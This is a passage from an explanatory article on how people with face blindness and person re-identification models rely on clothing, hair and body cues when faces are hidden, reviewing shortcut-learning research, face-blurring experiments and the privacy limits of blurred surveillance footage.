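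People can also respond by gathering more information from a cue. *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails* used images whose faces contained almost no information about identity. Participants were near chance when they saw only the face, but accurate when they saw the whole person, and just as accurate when the face was missing. They said they had relied heavily on the face, but their gaze had moved towards the body. In *The role of the face and body in person identification* (Phillips, Allyson and O'Toole, 2013), participants matching the poorest images did equally well with the face, the body or the whole picture. The accuracy in both experiments could be explained by people always relying on the body, even when the face is informative. The eye movements are better evidence of fallback, because people looked more at the body when it was more useful than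 the face.

### Why training favours easy cues

How much a model relies on clothing depends on its training. Trained networks tend to settle on simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better, a tendency called simplicity bias. One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a cue the network learns early leaves little pressure to learn other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation".

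*Gradient Starvation* (2020) worked out the mathematics for cross-entropy loss, a standard training objective. If the network gives the right answer a log-odds score of m, the loss on that example is log(1 + e^−m), and the example pushes the network to change with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training, m is about 0 and the push is 0.5. Suppose clothing is easy to learn and soon gives a score of 4 by itself. The push then falls to 0.018, which leaves only about a twenty-eighth of it to teach the network about faces. For someone who has changed coats, clothing might give a score of −4, and the push is then 0.98. A few coat changes in the training data could therefore do a good deal to teach the network about faces. With the triplet loss described earlier, the push falls all the way to zero once the stranger's image is far enough away.

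The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network can fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Following the arrows does no harm if the network also learns chess, but once it follows them, nothing in the training pushes it to learn chess. The formal proof covers a simplified network with two features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to coarse patterns in images, notes that the original work did not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

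The classic demonstration of simplicity bias distinguishes constant reliance on a cue from falling back on it when another cue fails. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained image networks on pictures made of two halves. One class had a handwritten 0 joined to a photograph of a car, and the other had a 1 joined to a truck. A network trained only on the photographs got 95.4% right. But after training on both halves, shuffling the photographs between pictures made no difference, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, even though the photographs still matched the right answers. The networks relied completely on the digits and did not fall back on the photographs.

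Shah and colleagues found the same with artificial data. When they removed the simplest cue before training, new networks learned the harder cues and reached 100%, so the networks could learn these cues but did not while an easier one was available. In another experiment, the networks still relied on the simple cue even though it was right only 95% of the time and the harder cues were always right.

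Those results are six years old, and newer work complicates them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs and found that networks do generally attend to the photographs, if the strongest components of what they learn are taken to be the important ones. Perhaps a network can pick up a cue without using it in its answers. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) still found the bias in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, which planted artificial shortcuts in training images and tested networks with and without them. Vision transformers, especially those given no information about position, ignored the real features almost entirely. Convolutional networks trained at low learning rates were less prone to this.

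The amount of training data also affects which cue a model uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, counting both the rule and the errors it leaves. Suppose a clothing rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per picture, while a face rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05. The clothing rule gives the shorter total description up to 2,000 pictures, after which the face rule does. In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted switching points correlated with the actual ones at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. More data won't prevent a model from using a shortcut that predicts the training data better than the reliable cue does. In the same paper, networks with enough data stopped relying on the digits and used a complicated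 but unreliable watermark instead.

It is still unsettled what makes a cue easy to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* finds that networks first learn whatever varies most across the raw data, which was colour in its images of coloured digits. A coat fills far more of a surveillance image than a face does, so this would favour clothing, though the experiment did not involve people. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks only favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns are frequent because of nature or the way we collect data. If so, models would match people by their coats largely because datasets show each person in a single outfit.

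People learn easy rules first too. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants had to learn a simple rule and its exceptions, and they tended to pass through a stage of using only the rule. Participants at that stage switched to the full solution in 30.4% of moves between blocks of trials, compared with 11.5% for those using other strategies. Putting the simple examples first substantially reduced the bias towards using only the rule.

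### A test that separates them

*Gradient Starvation* reports a small early version of the test needed here. Networks learned to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a colour that usually matched the answer in training and usually contradicted it in the test. An ordinary network got 23.9% of the test pictures right, and one trained with a penalty on large output scores got 67.2%. When the experimenters erased the digits and left only the misleading colour, both got 9.4%. The second network used shape when there was one and colour when there was not, which looks just like fallback. The paper attributes this to the network having learned both cues, with shape normally outweighing colour. On that account, the network was relying on colour even when shape was present, which makes this standing reliance rather than fallback.

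A fuller test would cross two factors. The face is either visible or hidden, and the secondary cue is true, swapped or neutral: the person's usual coat, a coat that belongs to another candidate, or a plain garment that identifies nobody. If the coat in the earlier example is worth +2, −2 and 0 in these cases, a model with fixed weights gives these totals for the right person:

| | Usual coat | Neutral coat | Another candidate's coat |
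|---|---|---|---|
| Face visible | +6.5 (99.8%) | +4.5 (98.9%) | +2.5 (92%) |
| Face hidden | +2.5 (92%) | +0.5 (62%) | −1.5 (18%) |

In each row, the coat's effect is the value for the usual coat minus the value for the other candidate's coat. This is 4 in both rows, so the interaction, the change in the coat's effect when the face is hidden, is zero. In percentages, however, the coat makes a difference of 7 points with the face visible and 74 with it hidden. An experimenter who compared only percentages would report that the model relied on clothing about ten times as much when the face was hidden, although no weight had changed.

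Suppose instead that the coat's weight rises by half, either only while the face is hidden (fallback) or permanently, through new training (relearning).

| | Coat effect, face visible | Coat effect, face hidden | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing reliance | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fallback | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| After relearning | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Standing reliance and relearning both give an interaction of zero, so experimenters have to run the test before and after any new training to tell them apart. Comparing results with those for a neutral coat shows whether a familiar coat helps a model, a misleading one hurts it, or both.

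Experimenters would first have to convert similarity scores to log-odds, using pairs of images whose identities they know. Counting right and wrong answers can miss an effect. In *The modulatory effects of facial cues and familiarity in face recognition*, a change of hairstyle or hair colour slowed people's answers but left their accuracy at ceiling. A black rectangle over the face may also make the picture unlike the images a network was trained on, and so disturb how it handles the rest of the picture, including the clothing. Covering an equal area of background in a second set of images would help to check for this.

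Several levels of blur are better than one. Research on language models shows why. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single layers of a language model and found that a later layer often contributed more to the answer, partly making up for the loss without any retraining. It looked as if a spare part had switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, instead changed the main signal in steps, in four language models that were judging statements true or false. They describe the contribution of a later component as

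E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the main signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Take a component with own = 1 and γ = −2. It contributes −1 while the signal is intact and +1 once the signal is gone. It seems to come to the rescue, but γ was −2 all along. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope of this kind. A part that switched on would have stayed flat and then risen.

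The same approach would work for faces, by plotting the coat's effect against the amount of blur. A flat line would mean standing reliance on the coat. A rise would count as fallback if it wasn't due to the mask or the scoring. A steady rise would suggest a fixed link between the face and coat cues, while a sudden rise would suggest a separate mechanism that starts when the face becomes unreadable.

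### People and models in the same test

A literature search found no study that gave people with prosopagnosia and recognition models the same crossed test. The closest study, by Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues, recorded electrical brain activity while PS and a comparison group looked at 49 pictures of faces, animals, objects and scenes. PS's activity resembled the early layers of an image-recognition network more than the comparison group's did, and the later layers less. This is evidence about where her processing goes wrong, but the study did not swap any cues. *Scanning faces* trained networks to tell the eye movements of people with acquired prosopagnosia from those of other people, but did not study how the networks themselves recognise faces.

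Some experiments on patients cover part of the design. Jansari and colleagues showed DY, a patient with acquired prosopagnosia, 42 famous faces with the eyes, nose and mouth cut out. In the earlier experiment they were following, removing these features reduced ordinary viewers to 63.8% of their score with whole faces, and a man with impaired object recognition to 33.3%. The hair and outline remained, so these pictures belong in the cell where the face is hidden and the secondary cue is true. Putting one celebrity's hair on another would supply the swapped cue.

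The full test can't be run on people with prosopagnosia alone, because nobody can restore their face recognition for the "face visible" condition. Experimenters would have to compare them with other people. If prosopagnosia only removes the evidence from the face, a coat should have the same effect, in log-odds, on both groups. A larger effect in people with prosopagnosia would point to fallback or relearning, but experimenters could not tell which from this test, because an adult who has had the condition for decades has also had decades of practice at recognising people by their clothing.

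## When the face is hidden, what do person-recognition models go by?

The simplest test is to blur the faces and run the same searches again. Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) did this in *How important are faces for person re-identification?* to learn whether researchers could share surveillance images without exposing the people in them. They tested six re-identification models on five standard datasets, with images from places such as a campus supermarket and an airport. A face detector located each face, and a filter blurred it until no identifying features were left.

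| Training images | Test images | Average mAP | Average rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 58.07 | 66.69% |
| Original | Blurred | 56.68 | 65.45% |
| Blurred | Blurred | 57.44 | 66.25% |

Blurring the faces lowered the models' mAP by 1.39 points, and retraining them on blurred images recovered a little over half of that. The paper's thirty individual results average somewhat lower, at 52.9 before blurring and 51.6 after, but the drop is about the same. A few combinations of model and dataset had larger drops. A model called BoT lost only half a point of rank-1 accuracy on the supermarket images, but on another dataset its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 51.7%, and retraining raised it to 59.2%.

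The models in the second row of the table were trained with faces visible and not retrained, so their scores show how well they could already recognize people from other cues. The models in the third row were retrained, but it is hard to say what they learned. They may have given more weight to clothing, or they may just have adapted to the blurred patch.

A weak blur does not explain the small drop. Dietlmeier and colleagues also tried blacking out the faces, pixelating them, replacing them with a flat colour and filling them in from the surroundings. On the supermarket images, BoT's mAP was 94.1 with the faces visible and stayed between 93.4 and 94.0 whichever method they used. The face detector missed about one face in ten on three of the datasets, but scaling up the average drop to allow for that raises it only to about 1.5 points.

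The size of the faces is a better explanation. In one dataset, VIPeR, the images are 48 by 128 pixels, and many show people from the side or from behind. Even at a very sensitive setting, the detector found a face in only 42% of the images from one camera and 8% from the other. Where it found none, the experimenters blurred the place where a face would usually be, an area of 20 by 19 pixels. The face recognition system that da Hora describes works from a square of 112 by 112, which has 33 times as many pixels. A face of 380 pixels contains little identifying detail. The experiment therefore shows that faces add little to re-identification when they look as they usually do on surveillance cameras, but not that a model would ignore a clear face.

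### Hiding the face after a change of clothes

*Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason for the small drop. Nearly all the datasets in the blurring experiment showed each person in a single outfit, so the models could have recognized people by their clothes when the face was blurred.

The weighted sum in the previous section shows how that could happen. With the weights used there, hiding the face lowers the chance of picking the right person by between 7 and 8 percentage points if they are wearing their usual coat (from 99.8% to 92%). If they are wearing a plain coat that identifies nobody, hiding the face lowers it by about 37 points (from 98.9% to 62%). The face has the same weight in both cases, but hiding it makes less difference in the first because the usual coat is enough to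 identify the person most of the time.

Metz and colleagues tested the idea on four networks trained to recognise people from pictures of the whole body. The networks had learned from almost two million images of 4,788 people, taken from nine datasets, four of which included changes of clothes. The test images came from PRCC and HumanID, two collections in which people appear in more than one outfit. HumanID is a set of videos filmed from several angles. The researchers put a black box over every face their detector found and left images with no detected face unchanged.

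This time, hiding the face made the networks less accurate on most measures. Accuracy fell more on HumanID, the harder of the two collections, and more for ranking the right person first than for ranking them in the top 20. The two more accurate networks lost less accuracy than the other two.

A second test used only the faces, cropped from the same pictures. None of the networks had been trained specifically on faces, but all could recognise them to some extent, and the two stronger networks did best. Metz and colleagues conclude that stronger networks make better use of the face when it is visible and depend on it less when it is not.

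Either fallback or standing reliance on the body could produce that result. A network that always gets a lot of evidence from the body has more left when the face is hidden, even if it gives the body no extra weight. The crossed test described earlier could tell the two apart, but Metz and colleagues did not swap anyone's clothes.

It is also uncertain whether stronger networks handle hidden faces better. In *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Myers, Hill and colleagues (2025) tested the same four networks on much harder footage. Some of it came from drones and some from cameras up to a kilometre away, and everyone wore different clothes in the test than in the reference pictures. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for clips with and without a usable face.

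| Network | Face included | Face restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-BIDDS | 38.0% | 33.9% |
| BIDDS | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| LCRIM | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| NLCRIM | 13.7% | 13.4% |

Here the strongest network lost the most, about 11% of its score, and the weakest lost about 3%, which is the opposite of what Metz and colleagues found. This comparison is less controlled, though, because the two columns come from different clips, and the clips without a usable face may have been harder in other ways.

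In both experiments, the networks still recognised many people when the face was hidden and clothing could not help. They must have been using other cues, such as build, posture or the shape of the head.

### What a change of clothes costs

Changing someone's clothes usually reduces recognition accuracy far more than hiding their face does. Liang and Rawat (2025) explain in *DIFFER* that traditional re-identification relies on appearance and clothing, and assumes that people wear the same outfit every time a camera films them. PRCC, a dataset of about 34,000 images of 221 people, each in two outfits, is useful for testing that assumption. Two of its cameras filmed people in the same clothes, and a third filmed them in different clothes on another day.

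The latest results on PRCC come from *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026). The paper lists seven methods, including MINER itself, that put the right person first in every search when the clothes are the same. When the clothes are different, these seven methods score between 55.2% (CAL, a method from 2022) and 74.5% (MINER).

All seven were designed to cope with changes of clothes. CLIP-ReID, which was not, scored 17.5% on the changed-clothes test. This is the model that Balasubramanian found much worse on photographs of celebrities than on surveillance images.

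Video gives similar results, though the newest methods have closed most of the gap. *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) compares methods on CCPG, a set of videos of 200 people who change their whole outfit, only the top half, only the bottom half, or only their bag. The bag condition is close to a same-clothes test. The table shows some of these figures beside those from PRCC. PiT and BiggerGait are earlier video methods, and IDWorld is the paper's own.

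| Method | Data | Same clothes | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL, 2022 | PRCC | 100.0% | 55.2% |
| DIFFER, 2025 | PRCC | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| MINER, 2026 | PRCC | 100.0% | 74.5% |
| PiT, 2022 | CCPG | 91.0% | 41.0% |
| BiggerGait, 2025 | CCPG | 97.5% | 89.8% |
| IDWorld, 2026 | CCPG | 97.9% | 92.3% |

PiT depended more on jackets and shirts than on trousers. It scored 64.3% when people changed only the clothes on their bottom half and 47.6% when they changed only those on their top half. IDWorld scored 94.0% and 94.9% respectively, so which half they changed made almost no difference to its results.

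Clothing may not account for the whole gap on PRCC. The changed-clothes pictures were also taken on a different day with a different camera, and some people may have worn their hair differently. The scores of 100% also don't show whether a method found the right person easily or only narrowly. Still, a loss of 25 to 45 points is much larger than the 1.4 points of mAP that models lost on test images with blurred faces.

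A model can depend heavily on clothing and still learn something about the person wearing it. The PRCC test includes about 70 people, so guessing would be right a little over 1% of the time. When the clothes change, even CAL is right about forty times as often.

### How training changes the weight of clothing

The gap has narrowed because researchers changed the models' training data. MINER, a method for choosing training images, selects pairs of pictures in which clothes make the same person look very different, and groups them with pictures of other people who look similar. A model that matches people by their clothes is then wrong much more often than it would be with randomly chosen pictures, and wrong answers push a network to learn another cue, as the earlier section on gradient starvation explained.

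Nir and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on PRCC:

| | Other people chosen at random | Other people who look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Outfits chosen at random | 67.1% | 72.0% |
| Very different outfits | 67.5% | 73.6% |

On PRCC, adding people who look similar improved rank-1 accuracy by about 5 points, but choosing very different outfits added less than half a point by itself. On a collection of celebrity photographs, different outfits helped more than people who look similar (1.7 points compared with 1.0). The celebrities' clothes, poses and surroundings vary much more than those in PRCC, so there may have been more to gain from choosing the most different pictures.

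This is relearning, in the sense used earlier. It does not seem to make the model worse when clothes are a reliable cue, because MINER still gets every same-clothes search on PRCC right.

IDWorld works differently, and it comes closer to fallback. From one video, it estimates what its description of the person would be under five other conditions: in a plain grey outfit, as a bare silhouette, from the side, from behind, and in a close-up of the head. It does this with lists of numbers and does not draw any pictures. To compare two videos, it calculates

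D = d₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅,

where d₀ is the distance between the original descriptions, d₁ to d₅ are the distances under the five conditions, and each w is a weight. The smaller D is, the better the match.

The system sets the weights for each pair of videos by estimating whether the two outfits differ and whether the cameras saw the person from different directions or heights. If the outfits differ, it gives more weight to the conditions that do not depend on clothing. In one example, where the cameras were at different heights and the person faced different ways, the weight of the side view rose from 0 to 1.6 and that of the back view from 0 to 1.8.

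This is a kind of fallback, but the designers planned it. They wrote a starting table of weights, required that a bigger difference between the videos never have a smaller effect, and then adjusted the table using the training data. The network did not learn on its own to use other cues when a person's coat changes.

### Which cue was the main one?

This undermines the comparison with prosopagnosia. People with face blindness fall back on clothing because they have trouble recognizing faces, but many re-identification models rely mainly on clothing even when the face is visible. When such a model matches a coat in a picture with a blurred face, it is using the same cue as before the blurring, not falling back on a new one.

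A model that relies on clothing loses its main cue when people change clothes, much as people with face blindness lack the use of faces. One study suggests that such a model may not use the face instead, at least in surveillance footage. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) presents 117,455 images of 1,847 people in Iran and Iraq. Many of the women wear hijabs, and some of the footage shows religious ceremonies where most people are in black, so clothing is less help than usual in telling people apart. Even so, blurring the faces only slightly reduced the performance of models trained on these images.

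The reason may be that the faces were not much use either. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues selected searches in which the face was clearly visible in the query and in at least a tenth of the pictures of the same person. They then compared a dedicated face recogniser with CLIP-ReID, which uses the whole picture. CLIP-ReID was more accurate, and combining the two gave slightly worse results than CLIP-ReID alone. They attributed these results to low resolution, poor lighting and awkward angles.

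It makes sense to go by the body and clothes in pictures like these. People with ordinary face recognition also went by the body in the experiments with poor images described earlier. A model that matches coats in grainy footage is therefore behaving more like them than like someone with prosopagnosia.

Some models don't depend mainly on clothing. The networks that Metz and colleagues tested were trained on data that included many people in more than one outfit, and IDWorld loses less than 6 points when the whole outfit changes. Such models may rely mainly on body shape, or on no one cue clearly more than the others. An experimenter has to find out which cue, if any, each model relies on most before deciding what would count as losing it.

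### What face recognisers see besides the face

A dedicated face recogniser is a better match for the human case because it relies mainly on the face. Its input is cropped tightly around the head, which cuts out most of the person's clothes. But the crop usually includes some hair and a bit of the background, and sometimes a collar, so the recogniser can use these too.

Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, measured how much nine face recognisers do so. They used photographs of 1,000 celebrities, with 10 to 20 of each. Their method is a form of attribution, which means estimating how much each part of a picture contributed to the result. It takes two photographs of the same person, computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and works backwards through the network to see which places in the picture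 affected the match. For each place, the score is

M = max(0, g₁) × A₁ + max(0, g₂) × A₂ + …,

where each A is the strength of one of the network's responses at that place, and each g measures how sensitive the match is to that response. Negative values of g count as zero. If a place has responses of 2 and 3, with sensitivities of 0.5 and −0.4, its score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. A separate program then labels every pixel as nose, hair, clothes, background and so on.

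For some of these labels, the table shows each one's share of the pixels that contributed to a match. The ranges cover all nine models, and most of the remainder is facial skin.

| Region | All contributing pixels | The top 1% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | 8–13% | 3–8% |
| Background | 7–13% | 4–8% |
| Clothes | 1–2% | about 1% |
| Nose | 8–12% | 19–30% |

Face recognisers make some use of hair and background, but the pixels that matter most are concentrated in the middle of the face. Clothing hardly matters, probably in large part because the pictures show so little of it.

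These percentages are easy to misread because they count pixels, and hair takes up a lot of space in most portraits. If hair filled 20% of a picture but accounted for only 10% of the contributing pixels, the network would be using it less than the average part of the picture. The method also covered only layers near the start of each network, since later layers are too coarse to separate a nose from a cheek. What happens to the information from the hair in those later layers is unknown.

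To check the method, Borsukiewicz and colleagues blacked out the 1% of pixels with the highest scores. Similarity between photographs of the same person, which initially averaged about 0.47, fell by 0.115, compared with only 0.029 when the same number of pixels were blacked out at random. This suggests the method does find places that matter. But the experimenters did not cover the hair alone or give one celebrity another's hair, so the result does not show how often a face recogniser would fail if someone changed their hairstyle.

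The parts of the image that mattered most also varied from person to person. Among ten people whose results the paper gives in detail, hair made up between 1% and 9% of the most important pixels. Glasses made up 15% for one person and none for four others. This is a little like how some people with prosopagnosia look for whatever is distinctive about each face, and both methods can fail when someone takes off their glasses. The resemblance is loose, though, because the network processes the whole picture at once instead of going through a list of features.

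Liang and Rawat warn that hairstyle, pose or surroundings may still mislead a whole-body recognition model trained only to ignore clothes.

The evidence suggests that face recognisers rely a little on hair and background even when the face is visible. Attribution on pictures of uncovered faces cannot show whether that reliance grows when the face is covered.

### Blurred faces can still be searched for

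Dietlmeier and colleagues concluded from their experiment that blurring faces makes a dataset safe to release while keeping it useful for re-identification research. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if a model still finds the right person almost as often as before, anyone with such a model can find people in the blurred pictures.

A strong blur destroys the fine detail of a face, and software that sharpens the image can only invent a plausible face. But nobody needs to restore the face if the clothes are enough to identify someone. Suppose a railway station publishes a day's footage with every face blurred. Someone who photographed a colleague that morning could use the photo to search for the same clothes and follow the colleague from camera to camera. The footage alone would not give the colleague's name, but the person searching already knows it.

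Blurring faces makes it much harder to match someone in the footage with a passport photograph or profile picture, where the clothes are probably different and most of the body is out of the frame. Changing clothes also used to protect people, because earlier methods lost track of about half of those who did. That protection is getting weaker. When Ye and colleagues tested IDWorld on a collection of 200 people, it put the right person first in 92% of searches after a complete change of outfit.

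Some systems can recognise people without seeing their faces. Nir and colleagues entered MINER in a 2026 competition for recognising people from overhead cameras, where faces are out of view. With colour images, MINER's top match was the right person in 99.8% of searches, and the winning entry's was right in all of them. People wore the same clothes throughout, which must have helped. But MINER also scored 97.2% with images from a depth camera, which records the distance to each point but no colour, so it can't have been relying on the colour of clothing there. The average entry scored 85.7% with colour images and 47.1% with depth images, so MINER's accuracy is not yet typical.

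### Similar clothes can lead to the wrong person

A system that depends on clothing will also tend to confuse people who dress alike, just as the survey participant mixed up two mothers in matching red jackets and the retired teacher could not tell her grandsons apart in their dark swimwear.

The images from Iran and Iraq show how serious the problem could be. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues trained CLIP-ReID and another leading model, SOLIDER, on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. CLIP-ReID ranked the right person first in 61% of searches and SOLIDER in 51%. Both score over 95% on Market1501, the supermarket dataset. Models trained only on the supermarket images were right in just 9% to 12% of searches on the Iran and Iraq images.

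In these tests the model always returns a top result, even if it is a poor match. A deployed system can set a similarity threshold and return nothing when no one meets it. But a threshold doesn't help much when two people are dressed in black and the model gives the wrong one a high score. Someone could also exploit this weakness by dressing like the person they want to be mistaken for.

Both models were less accurate when searching for women. CLIP-ReID ranked the right person first in 68% of searches for men and 46% of searches for women, and SOLIDER did so in 60% for men and 35% for women. The collection has more than twice as many men as women, so Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues retrained the models with equal numbers of each. CLIP-ReID's gap widened slightly, to 70% for men and 45% for women. The researchers attribute the gap to hijabs and modest dress, which make women look more alike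 and leave fewer distinctive features.

Similar clothes are probably only part of the reason. Pictures that show less than half of a person's body are harder to match whatever the person is wearing, and 74 of the 91 such pictures in the test were of women.

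## If one unreliable cue is blocked, does the model turn to another?

A model trained on people who change their clothes has to recognise them by something else. That could be the face or build, but it could also be another cue that changes, such as hairstyle. The best-controlled evidence on whether models switch from one unreliable cue to another comes from pictures of cars.

### Cars, backgrounds and objects

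In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made a set of pictures called UrbanCars by pasting together separate photographs. Each picture has a car in the middle, another object on the right and a scene behind them. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks and vans.

In the training pictures, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear equally often with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows. The two shortcuts, background and object, are independent, so both indicate the right answer in 90.25% of the pictures (0.95 × 0.95), only one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. In the test pictures, all combinations are equally common.

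An ordinary network's accuracy was 97.6% when weighted to match the training mix. Li and colleagues then measured how far accuracy dropped when the background, the object or both were misleading, and repeated this with methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One of these, SUBG, uses labels for the background or object to discard training pictures until unusual pairings are as common as usual ones.

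| Training | Accuracy, usual mix | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Objects balanced | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Backgrounds balanced | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Both balanced | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing the objects stopped the network relying on them (accuracy rose slightly when they were misleading), but the drop in accuracy from a misleading background nearly quadrupled. Li and colleagues named this problem after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They tried four methods that use shortcut labels, giving each method the labels for only one of the two shortcuts at a time. In all eight cases, the drop from the other shortcut grew, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9.

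### Did the other shortcut gain weight?

A larger drop does not have to mean that the network gives the background more weight. In the pictures with a misleading background, the object is still the usual one, so it favours the right answer. A network that no longer uses objects loses that help. The accuracies behind the first two rows of the table show how much this matters:

| Training | Neither misleading | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
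|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Objects balanced | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

When both cues are misleading, the two networks do about equally badly. They differ most when only the background is misleading. The usual object then lets the ordinary network answer correctly in most cases, but the other network ignores objects and so can't use that cue.

The comparison is fairer in log-odds, the scale used earlier for the weighted sum of cues. A misleading background lowered the ordinary network's log-odds by about 3.0 on average and the balanced network's by about 3.9, a 30% larger effect. In the other seven cases, the effect of the unlabelled shortcut changed by less than 10% in either direction. So most of the whac-a-mole effect in these experiments seems to be reliance that was already there but hidden by the other shortcut. The conversion is rough,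 because some pictures are harder than others and each method also changed how well the network recognised the cars themselves.

The clearest shift from one shortcut to the other happened during ordinary training. After one pass through the training pictures, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of a balanced set of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass with the same training, both figures were between 71% and 72%.

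This shift is a problem for methods that try to find shortcuts without labels. One such method, JTT, trains a network briefly and uses it to guess which pictures contradict the shortcut. When that first network was trained for one pass through the data, JTT reduced the drop from a misleading background to 8.1 points but raised the drop from a misleading object to 13.3. With two passes, the drop was 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

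### Reducing both at once

SUBG reduced all three drops when it had labels for both shortcuts, but it also lowered overall accuracy. The rarest combination makes up 0.25% of the pictures of each type of car, so balancing all four combinations leaves about 1% of the training set. DI, another method with both sets of labels, kept 89.0% accuracy, and none of its drops was larger than 2.2 points.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, does not need labels for each picture, but engineers have to know which kinds of shortcut to expect. It trains separate final layers on pictures with swapped backgrounds, pictures with swapped objects and unaltered pictures. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the other layers accordingly. Accuracy was 96.7%, with drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The designers built the method to change how much each cue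 counts from picture to picture, as in the system described earlier that adjusts its weights when two outfits differ.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Many of its training pictures of cardboard boxes have a watermark in Chinese. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures cut one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. In a version of that network with a retrained final layer, the watermark raised accuracy on boxes by 30 points. Training the network on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, increased this gain to 36 points. But the test set has only 50 pictures of boxes, so the difference between the two gains is three pictures.

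The software toolkit *VB-Mitigator* (2025) compared many methods and found that several designed for a single bias did poorly on UrbanCars, while DI again did well. In *MiMu* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained networks on photographs with natural backgrounds, with added watermarks, or with both. Networks relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. Networks trained with both coped better with misleading backgrounds than those trained with backgrounds alone, so adding a second shortcut seems to have reduced reliance on the first. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut may push a model towards a strong one.

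*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses networks' tendency to move from one shortcut to the next. In its example, most training pictures of cows are taken on grass in daylight and most pictures of camels in the desert at night. A network first learns to tell the animals apart by the background. If the pictures that fit this rule are removed, it goes by the lighting, and it learns what the animals look like only when the pictures that fit the lighting rule are gone too. The method drops each picture as soon as the network has learned it. The order in which pictures are dropped roughly ranks them by how many shortcuts they contain, and a second stage of training uses that ranking.

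Knowing what the shortcuts are may not be enough to remove them. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used network trained to match images with text, on UrbanCars. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. When both shortcuts were misleading, the classifier got 38.7% right in the worse of the two groups. Accuracy fell to 3.2% with PRISM, a method that asks a language model to guess the shortcuts and then removes them from the embeddings. When the researchers gave PRISM the true shortcuts, accuracy was 17.7%, still lower than without PRISM.

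Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's embeddings, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. That may be part of the reason, but the model did not trade one shortcut for the other. Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 68%, and the further drops from a misleading background and a misleading object both grew. It looks more like PRISM removed information needed to recognise the cars, which they also consider likely. FairerCLIP, which also has to be told what the shortcut is, did not fail. It got 58.1% right when it classified pictures by comparing them with text descriptions.

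Their own method finds pairs of pictures that show different types of car but have very similar embeddings, without specifying any shortcut. About 95% of these pairs share a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18% of all pairs showing different types of car. Training then pushes the embeddings of these pairs apart and pulls together those of dissimilar pictures of the same type of car. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 81.2%. Choosing training pictures of different people who look alike, which improved re-identification on PRCC, uses much the same principle.

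### From clothes to hair

Hair is the obvious candidate to replace clothing as a cue in person recognition. *MSP-REID* (He and Wan, 2026) argues that methods designed to ignore clothing often rely on hair. Many of these methods use software to label the parts of a person's body, then remove the clothes from the image and concentrate on the head. The software usually treats face and hair as one region, so a model can learn to recognise the hair.

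Their main remedy is to give each person in the training pictures several hairstyles. A program called HairFastGAN generates short, medium and long versions of the hair, which they paste back into the original picture. All the versions keep the same identity label, and training pulls their embeddings together. The finished model works on ordinary pictures.

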